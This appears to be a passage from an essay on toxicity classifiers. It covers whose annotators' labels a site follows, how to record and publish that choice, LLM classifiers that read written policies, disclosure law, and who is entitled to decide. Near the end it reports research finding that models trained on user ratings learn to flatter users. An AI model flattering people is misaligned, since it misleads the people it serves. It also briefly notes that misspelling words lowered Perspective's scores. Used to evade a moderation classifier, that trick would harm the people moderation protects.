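A list of seats still leaves out much of what a user would want to know. To make its choice fully explicit, a site would record in writing whose labels count, in what proportion, and the rule for turning them into a decision. The record would also cover which decisions the rule applies to, why the site adopted it, who decided, and how to object. A site can make its choice explicit in this way without publishing the record.

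### A record for an imagined forum

Suppose 30% of a guitar forum's members have been targets of abuse on the site. The moderators collect labels for 1,000 comments from 150 of these targets and 150 other members. Nobody objects to 780 of the comments, and 90% of each group calls another 100 toxic. The two groups disagree about the remaining 120. Eighty of these comments ridicule a member, and 70% of the targets but only 40% of the others call them toxic. The other 40 are crude jokes about nobody in particular, which 60% of the targets and 30% of the others call toxic.

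| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Removing a comment for all readers, but not warnings or suspensions |
| Whose labels | 150 members who have been targets of abuse on the forum and 150 who have not, with at most 200 comments each |
| Labels left out | Those of two people who often contradicted themselves on repeated comments |
| Proportion | Targets alone for comments that ridicule a member; otherwise 30% targets and 70% others, as in the membership |
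| Rule | Remove the comment if more than half of the weighted labels are "toxic" |
| Reason | Targets have the most at stake when a comment ridicules a member, and its author can post a milder version |
| Who decided | The five moderators, by four votes to one, in March 2026 |
| How to object | The author, or anyone who reported the comment, can ask a moderator to review it; any member can propose a new rule at the yearly meeting |
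| Version | Classifier 3, trained in April 2026; the forum announces every later change |
| Errors that remain | Targets 5.8%, others 7.0%; on the 120 divisive comments, 40% and 50% |

Under a majority vote, the 80 comments that ridicule a member would stay up, because only 49% of members call them toxic (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%). The forum's rule removes them, which reduces the share of the targets' labels that the decision contradicts from 70% to 30% but raises the share of other members' labels it contradicts from 40% to 60%.

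| Rule | Targets, all comments | Targets, divisive comments | Others, all comments | Others, divisive comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.0% | 67% | 5.4% | 37% |
| The forum's rule | 5.8% | 40% | 7.0% | 50% |

The average member's error rate barely changes, from 6.5% to 6.6%, but the errors move from one group to the other. A member who dislikes the rule can point to the 50% figure. The record should include both sets of rates, since the overall ones are low mainly because most comments offend nobody. These figures also assume that the classifier applies the rule perfectly, so a real forum would have to measure the classifier's errors on new labels.

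The entries on how many comments each person labelled and whose labels the forum discarded follow advice from Fleisig and colleagues. Without a limit on comments per person, a few annotators can supply most of the labels. A filter for careless work can also delete a minority's opinions. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend recording any limits the developer placed on acceptable answers, because people can't easily challenge a boundary that emerged from an average.

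### Naming people or writing a rule

The guitar forum's record names people, but the moderators could instead have written a rule, such as "Remove comments that ridicule a member personally, but not comments that criticise their playing." A record of names and a written rule help different people.

With a written rule, authors can know in advance what they may post. Someone about to call another member "a little lunatic" can read the rule and stop. Knowing that 150 targets of abuse supplied the labels would give him only a vague idea of how his comment would be classified. But a rule doesn't show whose standard it expresses, because annotators can apply it consistently even if they disagree with it, as in the experiment with three sets of instructions.

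Naming the people whose labels a classifier follows shows whose standpoint it reflects. Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders whether a site removed her posts because the annotators had different politics. She could find out from the makeup of the jury of annotators, but not from a written rule. Naming people also makes new insults easier to handle, because the site can ask the same people about them instead of redrafting a rule.

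A site can also state its standard through decided cases, as courts do with precedents. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a classifier that finds similar posts in an editable library and takes a vote of their labels. Moderators can change the policy by editing the library, without changing the model that finds similar posts. Users could browse such a library, but they would have to infer the principle behind it, and they would still want to know who had decided the cases.

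In practice a rule nearly always needs people as well, because somebody has to decide what "ridicule" and "personally" mean.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier has to infer the site's policy from labelled examples, without access to the written version, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The model released with that post takes a policy and a comment as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

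According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a policy should contain instructions, definitions, criteria, and short examples of content that violates the policy and content that doesn't. It should avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and specify which rule takes precedence if two conflict. OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that its own model is too slow and costly to check every post on a large site.

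These classifiers have improved since then. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested several on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts, with a third settling disagreements, and 27 were judged harmful. Gemini 3.5, given Bluesky's policy, found about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Bluesky's existing system had caught about three, with no false alarms. These results are imprecise because they are based on only 27 harmful posts. They also depend on an explicit choice about whose labels count, in this case the researchers' own.

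The models flagged fewer posts when they were given more of the policy. Compared with short definitions of each category, detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts and improved F1 by up to 25%. Only 4% to 5% of individual verdicts changed, because most posts are harmless. For example, a model that flags 40 posts out of 1,000 instead of 80 has changed only 4% of its verdicts.

The models did not all apply the policy in the same way. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. When asked to justify verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated, both models left the same 40% of the policy's 177 rules uncited. If the site published the policy without naming the model, users would therefore not know which reading of the policy it enforces.

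Wording matters too. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge records of AI agents' behaviour against a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. Because models sometimes give different verdicts even when nothing changes, the researchers subtracted that background rate:

excess flips = flips after rewording − flips when repeating the same prompt.

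For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts.

| Model | Flips when repeated unchanged | Excess flips after rewording | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

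The last column shows that all the models follow the substance of a policy, since nearly every flip went from "unsafe" to "safe". Rewording had a much smaller effect, and on GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model, it had none beyond the background rate. But even that model's verdict changed about 6% of the time on an identical prompt, so two people with equally borderline comments might get different verdicts. Weng and colleagues tested agents' behaviour and deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rates for ordinary comments could be lower.

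A change with little overall effect can also help some users and harm others. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave an older model two edited versions of a policy for checking playlist requests on a music platform. One differed from the original in punctuation and the other was more concise. The model's accuracy was 78.9% with one and 79.0% with the other, but it made different mistakes, so some users would have had a request refused because of an edit that nobody considered a change of policy. Palla and colleagues propose logging every edit to the prompt and the reason for it.

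A site that uses such a classifier should therefore publish the exact text the model receives, the model's name and version, and a log of changes. This record would still be incomplete, because the model's developer has usually added instructions that take priority over the site's. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) also warns that communities may start to write rules that suit the software, and that volunteers who no longer apply the rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them.

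### The argument for openness

The argument that a site should publish its choice has three premises:

1. The site favours some people's labels whether or not it states a choice.
2. It owes reasons to the people whom its decisions bind.
3. Those people can contest the choice only if the site states it.

The first premise follows from the counting proof wherever groups disagree and one decision applies to everyone. A developer who knows that the groups disagree makes a choice whether she keeps the majority label or replaces it. If she doesn't know and takes the majority label by habit, a critic could fairly object that she hasn't chosen anything. Gordon and colleagues think many practitioners are unaware of the disagreement because they have never modelled each group's opinions.

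The second premise is more controversial. A dinner host doesn't owe guests a written account of which jokes are welcome. A hobby forum with 50 members is similar, since people can talk to the moderator or leave. The obligation to state the choice is stronger when people lose more by leaving, for instance if a site hosts most of a town's political discussion or controls an author's income. Fleisig and colleagues cite the view that people in a free society can find fair terms of cooperation without agreeing on the underlying values. Someone who loses under such terms still needs to know them to judge whether they are fair.

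The third premise is too strong, as Perspective shows. Outsiders have often criticised the results of this service, which Jigsaw is about to close. They could do so partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than most companies. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds, and its own finding that "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce that bias.

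But Jigsaw never stated whose judgement the Perspective API's scores represented. According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), panels of ten people rated comments for the original model, but Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. Its instructions to annotators also defined toxicity more broadly than its public definition did. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the public definition required a comment to be rude or disrespectful *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, while annotators could call a comment toxic if *either* was true.

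Jigsaw also retrained the model without keeping a public log of changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not announce all of them there. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a public collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. This reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Retraining was sensible, because slurs and coded language change, but a site that kept the same threshold could have ended up with a different moderation policy without anyone there choosing it.

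Outsiders could measure Perspective's results, such as its tendency to flag African-American English, but they couldn't find the cause. It could have been the annotators, their instructions or the selection of comments, and each would need a different remedy. So when a site doesn't state whose labels its classifier follows, people can still contest individual decisions and even show a pattern in them, but they can't argue about the choice itself or check whether the site has changed it. This weaker version of the third premise is enough to support stating the choice openly.

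Stating the choice openly doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to objections, so the record also needs a working procedure for handling them. Neumann and colleagues argue that because a language model can't take responsibility for a verdict, people must be able to appeal, and models should only assist or supplement human decisions. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company could evade blame for an unpopular removal by attributing it to a published jury. The company picked the jury and remains responsible for how it uses the verdict.

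### Reasons to leave the choice unstated

Some decisions may do more damage when people spell them out. *Tragic choices* (Calabresi and Bobbitt, 1978) discusses how societies ration goods such as kidney dialysis, where any method of deciding who gets treatment violates a value people hold dear. One method is to leave the decision to a body that gives no reasons, such as a jury. A society can then keep affirming that every life is beyond price, even though some patients don't get a machine. By this reasoning, the guitar forum should not have stated its choice openly. In its record, the forum tells 70% of its members that their opinion doesn't count when a comment ridicules someone, which may offend them more than the removals do.

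The comparison with rationing exaggerates what is at stake in most moderation. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Tragic Choices* points out that most of the book's examples come from medical technology, where the result can be life or death. Keeping the choice secret also works only until someone investigates, and outsiders exposed Perspective's biases by testing it with ordinary sentences. Members who discover a hidden rule may resent both the rule and the secrecy. Still, the argument for silence supports a compromise. Real juries deliberate in private, but everyone in court can see who the jurors are. A site could likewise publish its jury composition without ranking the groups' worth or explaining every verdict.

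The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a different reason for saying less. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular outcome, and that silence about the principles helps them live together. Of the four moderators who supported the forum's rule, one might think that targets judge abuse more accurately, another that they suffer more from it, and a third that they will leave without the rule. If the record had to give one official reason, the rule might lose its majority.

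However, Sunstein's argument is for keeping the reasons modest while the rule itself stays public. His main examples are judges, who publish their decisions and usually give some reasons, even if they avoid the deepest questions. The forum can likewise publish the rule and its error rates, and list the moderators' reasons side by side.

Publishing rules can also help people evade them. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may not want to disclose a model's instructions for this reason. The risk depends on what a site publishes. Knowing that targets of abuse hold half the seats on a jury would do little to help someone disguise an insult. A list of banned spellings or the exact threshold would help much more, and the site can withhold those. Secrecy gave Perspective limited protection anyway, since the 2017 paper showed that people could lower a comment's score by misspelling a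 word.

Gordon and colleagues want sites to go further and publish an interactive version of the jury, so that anyone can try different compositions. That would also let abusers test one wording after another until an insult passed. A site could reduce this risk by offering only a fixed set of sample comments. But some rewording is what the rule is meant to encourage, such as when a commenter reads it and turns a personal insult into a criticism of someone's playing.

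### The annotators' privacy

Stating openly whose labels count can expose the people who gave them. A jury composition may depend on traits such as sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could identify annotators by linking the data to other records. Members of small groups are the easiest to identify. If the guitar forum has one deaf moderator and its record mentions a label from a deaf moderator, members will know whose it is. Hartmann and colleagues add that the risk is greatest for the groups least able to bear it.

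Jury learning creates another problem, because its interface shows individual jurors and their predicted votes. If a site made this public, strangers could see a model's prediction of how a real person would react to a racist joke she has never read. She might face anger over a wrong prediction.

Much of the record doesn't require this detail. The forum can publish each group's size, share of the vote and error rate, and merge any group that is too small to be anonymous. It can also add random noise to the counts, an approach called differential privacy. In the simplest version, the noise has an average size of 1/ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, a count will typically be off by about two. That hardly matters for a group of 150, but it makes the count almost useless for a group of three, and the smallest groups are the ones that most need protection.

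Auditors may need individual labels as well as totals, and Fleisig and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels where possible. A site could give them to an outside auditor who must keep them confidential, and publish only the results. The site should also warn annotators before they start that someone may be able to infer their traits from their labels.

### What the law requires sites to disclose

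Companies have a commercial reason to say little. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much, and that this doesn't make Perspective worse than tools nobody can inspect. If openness mainly attracts criticism, few companies will choose it. A legal duty to disclose removes that disadvantage because it also applies to competitors.

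The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires part of the record. Under Article 14, a site's terms must describe its moderation policies and tools, including any use of algorithms, and the site must tell users about significant changes. If the site removes a comment, Article 17 generally entitles the author to a statement explaining why, which rule the comment broke, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. Article 20 gives authors and people who reported a comment access to a complaints system, and software alone may not decide the complaints. Article 15 requires the site to report at least once a year on indicators of its automated moderation's accuracy. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 15 and 20.

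None of these articles requires a site to disclose whose labels its classifier follows, or how often it contradicts each group. A site must report accuracy, but it can measure accuracy against its own ground truth. The guitar forum's classifier applies the forum's rule perfectly, so the moderators could truthfully report 100% accuracy. On the divisive comments, the classifier would still contradict half of the labels from members who have not been targets of abuse.

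The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2022 California passed a law requiring large platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A federal appeals court found in 2024 that these reporting requirements probably violated the platforms' right to free speech, and the state agreed the next year not to enforce them.

### Whether a site may weight labels by race or sex

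An open record may also reveal that a site treats people differently because of a protected trait. Gordon and colleagues compare a complaint about a jury's composition to a *Batson* challenge, in which one side in an American trial objects that the other removed a juror for an improper reason. The comparison is awkward for their proposal because those improper reasons include race and sex, two of the main traits their moderators used to allocate seats.

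The rules for court juries don't apply to websites, but other laws may. In the United States, the legal risk is clearest when a developer recruits paid annotators. Section 1981 of Title 42, a federal law from 1866, prohibits racial discrimination in making contracts, including those with freelancers. In the *Fearless Fund* case of 2024, an appeals court held that a grant competition open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated this law. A company that offered paid labelling work only to Black annotators would run a similar risk. If the annotators are employees, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also prohibits most discrimination by race or sex.

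Weighting labels that annotators have supplied is probably safer, because it doesn't deny anyone a contract. Pollsters routinely weight answers by race and sex so that a sample matches the population. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, and a private site could cite the ruling to defend its weights. A government body running a forum would have much less freedom, because American courts accept racial classifications by the state only in very narrow circumstances.

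The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about race, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, so a site will usually need annotators' explicit consent to record this information. The regulation does not give sex this protection. EU equality directives restrict discrimination by race and sex in employment and many services, but they let member states permit measures that compensate for disadvantage. It is unclear whether giving a group's labels extra weight in a toxicity classifier would qualify.

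Secrecy can't make an unlawful practice lawful, so these risks don't justify hiding the weighting. They do give a site reason to consider whether race or sex is the trait it needs. The guitar forum gave more weight to members who had been targets of abuse, whatever their race or sex, because that experience was its reason for listening to them. A site could also reserve seats for people who know a dialect. If a site adopts such a criterion as a stand-in for race, a court may treat it as racial discrimination, so this defence works only if experience or knowledge is the true reason.

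## Who is entitled to decide

According to the guitar forum's record, five moderators chose its rule by four votes to one. A member who dislikes the rule could ask what gave those five the right to choose it. Gordon and colleagues leave the choice of a jury to the practitioner who builds or deploys the classifier. They believe practitioners who choose deliberately will include a wider range of people than today's classifiers do.

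The makeup of a jury determines only part of what happens to a comment. Someone also decides which comments go to a jury, when to create a new jury, and what to do if a moderator disagrees with the verdict. A company could publicize a diverse jury, send it only the comments the company doesn't care about, and keep control of the rest. This is one reason Gordon and colleagues fear that platforms could use juries to escape blame.

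The company would still be responsible for the decisions, but that wouldn't entitle it to make them. A hospital, for example, is responsible for an operation that only the patient may authorise. Gordon and colleagues point out that no single person selects the jury in an American court, because the parties argue over its members. They suggest that people with a stake in a classifier might sometimes choose its jury in the same way.

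### Six claims to the choice

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes an AI system as an agent that acts for several "principals" at once, including its developers, the company behind it and the people it affects. A system can serve one principal perfectly and still fail another, so LaCroix treats the choice between them as a governance problem that engineering can't solve. For a toxicity classifier, at least six kinds of people could claim the right to make that choice.

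| Claimant | Ground of the claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Understands the classifier and how it fails | Technical skill gives no special insight into how much ridicule people should tolerate |
| Platform owner | Pays for the site and answers for it in law | May profit from decisions that harm users, who may have nowhere else to go |
| Community governed | Has to live under the rule | Can overrule the same minority every time, and gives no vote to outsiders whom the site harms |
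| People most affected | Have the most at stake, and often know most about the harm | Other people have a stake too, and somebody must decide who is "most affected" |
| Experts | Know the evidence on harm, language and law | Evidence about a comment's effects doesn't show which effects are worth preventing |
| Elected government | Answers to voters, and can compel companies that ignore everyone else | Could suppress criticism of itself, and has no mandate from users in other countries |

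The philosopher Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that no general principle determines who should decide, because the answer depends on what a practice is for and on local circumstances. In one of her examples, a donor should choose which charity gets his money, since charity is meant to be voluntary. A lecturer should usually set her own exam, because that tends to produce fair exams. A university department can hire by a vote of all its members or through a small committee, and the better method may depend on how divided the department is.

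Valentini also distinguishes who decides from how they should decide. A hiring committee, for example, should consider the interests of colleagues who have no vote. Some of the six claimants may likewise deserve to have their interests considered without getting a vote.

### A forum, a global platform and a medical scan

On the guitar forum, which members can easily leave, the moderators could reasonably choose the rule themselves or let the members vote on it. But targets of abuse are only 30% of the membership, so the other members could vote to repeal the rule that protects them. The forum could guard against this by requiring the moderators to consult the targets before any change to the rule.

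The owner of a global platform has a weaker claim to decide because people find it harder to leave, which gives the owner more power over people who never agreed on a common standard. A government has good grounds to prohibit threats and require an appeals process, but a ministry that ruled on individual lawful posts could use that power to protect itself from criticism.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) recommends that an independent, publicly visible panel of experts draft a large platform's guidelines and later hear appeals in the most controversial cases. Facebook's Oversight Board instead began with borderline cases, and could recommend policy but not set it. Many of its members were lawyers and judges, who reasoned as a court would and kept their own powers narrow. A board of psychologists or former moderators might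 have acted differently, so whoever appoints the experts strongly influences the result.

Medicine divides the choice more neatly. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability *p* that a shadow on a scan is cancer. Doctors may label the scan differently, but a biopsy usually shows who was right, so the developer should follow the doctors whose labels best match the biopsies. Whether to have a biopsy is a separate question. If a patient thinks a missed cancer is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she should have one when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when

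*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The threshold is 10% when *k* = 9 and 2% when *k* = 49. The doctor has the best claim to estimate *p*, and the patient has the best claim to choose *k*. Gordon and colleagues imagine a similar division, in which a doctor choosing between treatments consults a jury that reflects the patient's preferences about quality of life.

If biopsies are scarce, however, a patient who has one as a precaution makes others wait. A public health service may then need one threshold for everybody, and a body that answers to the public has a better claim to set it than any single patient or doctor.

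### Why asking society does not avoid the choice

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a practitioner who doesn't want to impose her own views can't avoid the ethical decision by building whatever society wants, because society has no single combined view. She first has to decide who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to aggregate them, and each choice can change the result.

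*Standing* means being among the people whose views count. Suppose the guitar forum has 1,000 members, and 490 of them think comments that ridicule a member are toxic. If only members vote, those comments stay up. Another 100 people left the forum after being ridiculed, and 80 of them would call the comments toxic. If they vote too, the comments come down by 570 votes to 530.

Age limits also affect who has standing. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that excluding young people can bias an AI system's values, for instance because younger people tend to be more accepting of LGBT people. A forum with many teenage members would face this problem.

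*Measurement* is how one finds out what those people think. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. If a self-driving car learned from her driving, it would speed, but if it asked her how she ought to drive, it would save energy. A forum member could likewise condemn ridicule in a survey yet open every thread that contains it. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future, in which estimated discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that future gains matter more than present ones, and an infinite rate means that they don't matter at all. Some of that variation comes from differences in the studies' topics, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in method.

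Aggregating people's opinions, whether by majority vote or another rule, also involves a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregation can't replace moral judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight.

Seth Baum distinguishes two motives designers have for asking society. Some think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and others would rather not think about ethics. His argument is most damaging to the second group, since they have to make ethical choices anyway. A third possible defence is that crowds are wise, but a designer can judge the crowd's answer to be better only by a standard that didn't come from the crowd.

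Putting the three choices to another vote doesn't help, because that vote also needs voters, a ballot and a counting rule. Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote".

### Who counts as affected

One answer is to give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the appeal of this idea to the basic intuition that democracy is meant to give people a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

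Who is affected depends on the decision. Allowing ridicule hurts the people ridiculed, banning it takes a way of speaking from their critics, and closing the forum takes it from everybody. But the decision depends on who votes, so nobody can list the voters without already knowing the result. The political theorist Robert Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one but can't serve the principle's original purpose of marking out separate groups of voters. It adds that if having a say depends on having an interest, people with different interests needn't have equal votes.

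Being affected by a decision isn't enough to entitle someone to vote on it. Valentini cites Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may be heartbroken but have no say in whom someone marries. Job applicants don't vote on who is hired either. The author of the meme comment has a lot at stake in its removal and should be able to appeal, but few people would let him vote on his own case.

A rival principle gives a say only to those who must obey a decision. It includes the guitar forum's members, since the rules bind them, but excludes a music teacher who has never joined the forum and whom its members ridicule every week. *Defining the demos* suggests limiting what a group may do instead of enlarging the group, just as a person's freedom does not usually include injuring others. The members could then decide how much they may tease each other, but they could not vote to allow harassment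 of the teacher.

Someone also has to set those limits. Political theorists call the general difficulty the boundary problem. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes Frederick Whelan, who thinks democratic theory can't solve the problem because a method of group decision "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who belongs to the group.

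### Where the regress can stop

There is good reason to doubt that a decision is legitimate only if a legitimately chosen group has authorised it, because that rule would make the decisions of every parliament and court illegitimate. Each group would need an earlier legitimate group to choose it, so no first group could qualify, and no later group could either.

Valentini justifies democracy by the values it serves, such as equality, stability and respect for rights, in the right circumstances. The forum's moderators could likewise defend their starting procedure by what it does for the members, without showing that an earlier vote approved it.

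A defensible starting point can still leave out people who ought to have a say, so it matters whether they can get the procedure changed. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which came about when men voted for it. An unjustly limited electorate can correct itself, but the people it excludes may have to wait a long time. The guitar forum lets any member propose a new rule at the yearly meeting, but this doesn't help the 100 people who left unless the moderators invite them.

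A developer can also count how many decisions depend on who gets to vote. In the forum's data, 780 comments stay up and 100 come down whether only the targets of abuse vote or all members do. The other 120 come down if only the targets vote and stay up if all members vote. The dispute over who is entitled to vote therefore affects 12% of the comments, and the moderators can run the classifier on the rest while the dispute continues.

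### Accepting a decision one disagrees with

Members may accept the forum's rule as a fair way to settle the matter even if it contradicts their own labels. Political scientists call this goodwill towards an institution diffuse support. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court's ruling on the 2000 presidential election, which the country quickly obeyed and which did not measurably harm the court's standing.

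In 2020 Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang tested whether juries of users could earn such support. They recruited 82 people to work in groups of six on disputed posts, and compared three processes. In the first, which resembled current practice, users saw the platform's decision and its reasons but had no say. In the second, jurors rated a post's toxicity, recommended an action and voted, all without seeing each other's answers. In the third, they discussed the post in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting.

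Participants rated the juries higher than current practice on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. Of the three options, 55% of participants ranked current practice last, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who favoured it mentioned its speed and trusted the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms. Participants also disagreed over whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it. All of them had just served as jurors, whereas most users of a large site would only hear about a jury's verdict.

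Pan and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each, about posts chosen because they divided opinion. They randomly varied whether each decision was attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users, and whether the post stayed up. Participants then answered five questions about the process, for a total score between 5 and 25.

Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best. The other differences could have been due to chance. Many participants feared that jurors would impose their own views. About half named the algorithm the most impartial process, but about a third named it the least trustworthy. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?" The survey included little information about who they were.

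Scores depended far more on whether people agreed with the decision than on the process used to make it. They differed by about 7.4 points between people who most wanted the opposite outcome and people who most wanted the one they got, four times the largest gap between processes. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, so some of this difference is to be expected, but the other questions gave consistent results. No process noticeably reduced the drop in scores among people who disagreed, though with 93 participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

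In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical panels that decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. They told respondents to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Who decides | Average rating |
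|---|---|
| 30 people from a nationally representative pool, tested and allowed to discuss | 4.2 |
| 30 people balanced by politics, tested and allowed to discuss | 4.2 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.2 |
| Three people balanced by politics, untested, without discussion | 3.6 |
| Three people from a nationally representative pool, untested, without discussion | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform, untested, without discussion | 3.2 |
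| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

The test covered reasoning and knowledge of the news. Increasing a jury from three people to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, Democrats did the reverse, and independents rated them about equally.

These ratings count against letting the head of a company decide personally, since participants thought that no more legitimate than tossing a coin. They also suggest that people who imagine losing under a good procedure feel roughly neutral, which is well short of willing acceptance. The participants saw no actual decisions, and neither experiment measured whether people obeyed a rule, complained or left. The experiments also didn't follow people who lose repeatedly, whose goodwill may run out, so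 the results are of little use for predicting how a persistent minority would react.

Perceived legitimacy also differs from entitlement to decide, since the public may like a biased panel or distrust a fair one because of a rumour. Low ratings are a sign that people may resist a site's decisions, but high ratings don't prove that the site has the right to make them.

### Citizen juries and public input

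Real people can also deliberate about the rules for an AI system before anyone builds it. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury of about 20 Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during shortages. After learning about the subject from expert witnesses and deliberating, they produced a list of households to prioritise, a list of values, and conditions for putting those values into practice.

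Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the jury brought in knowledge that expert-led ethics tends to leave out. But the format also narrowed the problem residents could raise and discouraged some ways of reasoning about it. A hired organisation set the demographic quotas, planned the sessions, and agreed the questions, scenario and witnesses with the researchers. These are examples of Baum's prior choices, and they can limit what a jury discusses. For example, a jury asked how an AI system should ration electricity may never get to consider whether an AI system should do it.

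A larger experiment involved the same choices. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two opinion groups, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. They then trained a model on the resulting principles. The organisers, not the public, had made three defensible choices: to give standing only to Americans, to measure opinion through votes on short statements, and to aggregate it by agreement between groups.

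Public input also attracts people who want to distort it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could bias an AI system by manipulating the values it learns from. The risk increases with the input's influence. A site can make it harder to flood the process with supporters by verifying identities and choosing participants at random, but both measures exclude some people with a legitimate interest.

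### The case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to calls for wider public participation in decisions about AI. He argues that most uses of AI don't need the kind of democratic approval that state power needs, and that legislatures and regulators already provide much of the oversight that campaigners want. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can cause injustice, and that participants may overlook moral problems that a wider view would reveal. He would rather make public agencies and other executive bodies more democratic.

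His first objection is convincing for the guitar forum, which has little power over anyone, but weaker for a platform that can cut off someone's income. The claim that existing institutions are already sufficient is also doubtful here, because even the European Union's moderation rules don't require a site to disclose whose labels its classifier follows. The cost may also be lower than it sounds. If 30 jurors seem as legitimate as 3,000, as Martel and colleagues found, a site could convene a small panel once a year to set the rule and leave individual comments to the classifier.

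In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues instead criticise "participation-washing", in which a company consults people so that it can claim their approval. They point out that machine learning already depends on many people's participation, much of it unrecognised, and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Kumar and colleagues' paid annotators participated as workers, since they supplied the labels but had no say in how a site would use them.

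They still want companies to involve people, but to recognise and pay for participation that amounts to work, and to build lasting relationships with the participants. For a toxicity classifier, a useful test is whether participants can change or block a rule. If their verdict is only advice, the company can blame them for decisions they had no power to make. A company that keeps a veto should have to explain why it follows or rejects their advice.

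### Preferences that no vote should count

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that some preferences should have no weight, however many people hold them. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for AI systems. A system should be as useful as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to different groups' values.

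Kazeev and Phan's main evidence is that people say they value accurate and honest answers, but tend to give higher ratings to chatbot replies that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings learns to flatter users. Kazeev and Phan also reject the proposal to let all the affected parties negotiate the standards, because parties with unacceptable values could use the negotiation to get those values endorsed.

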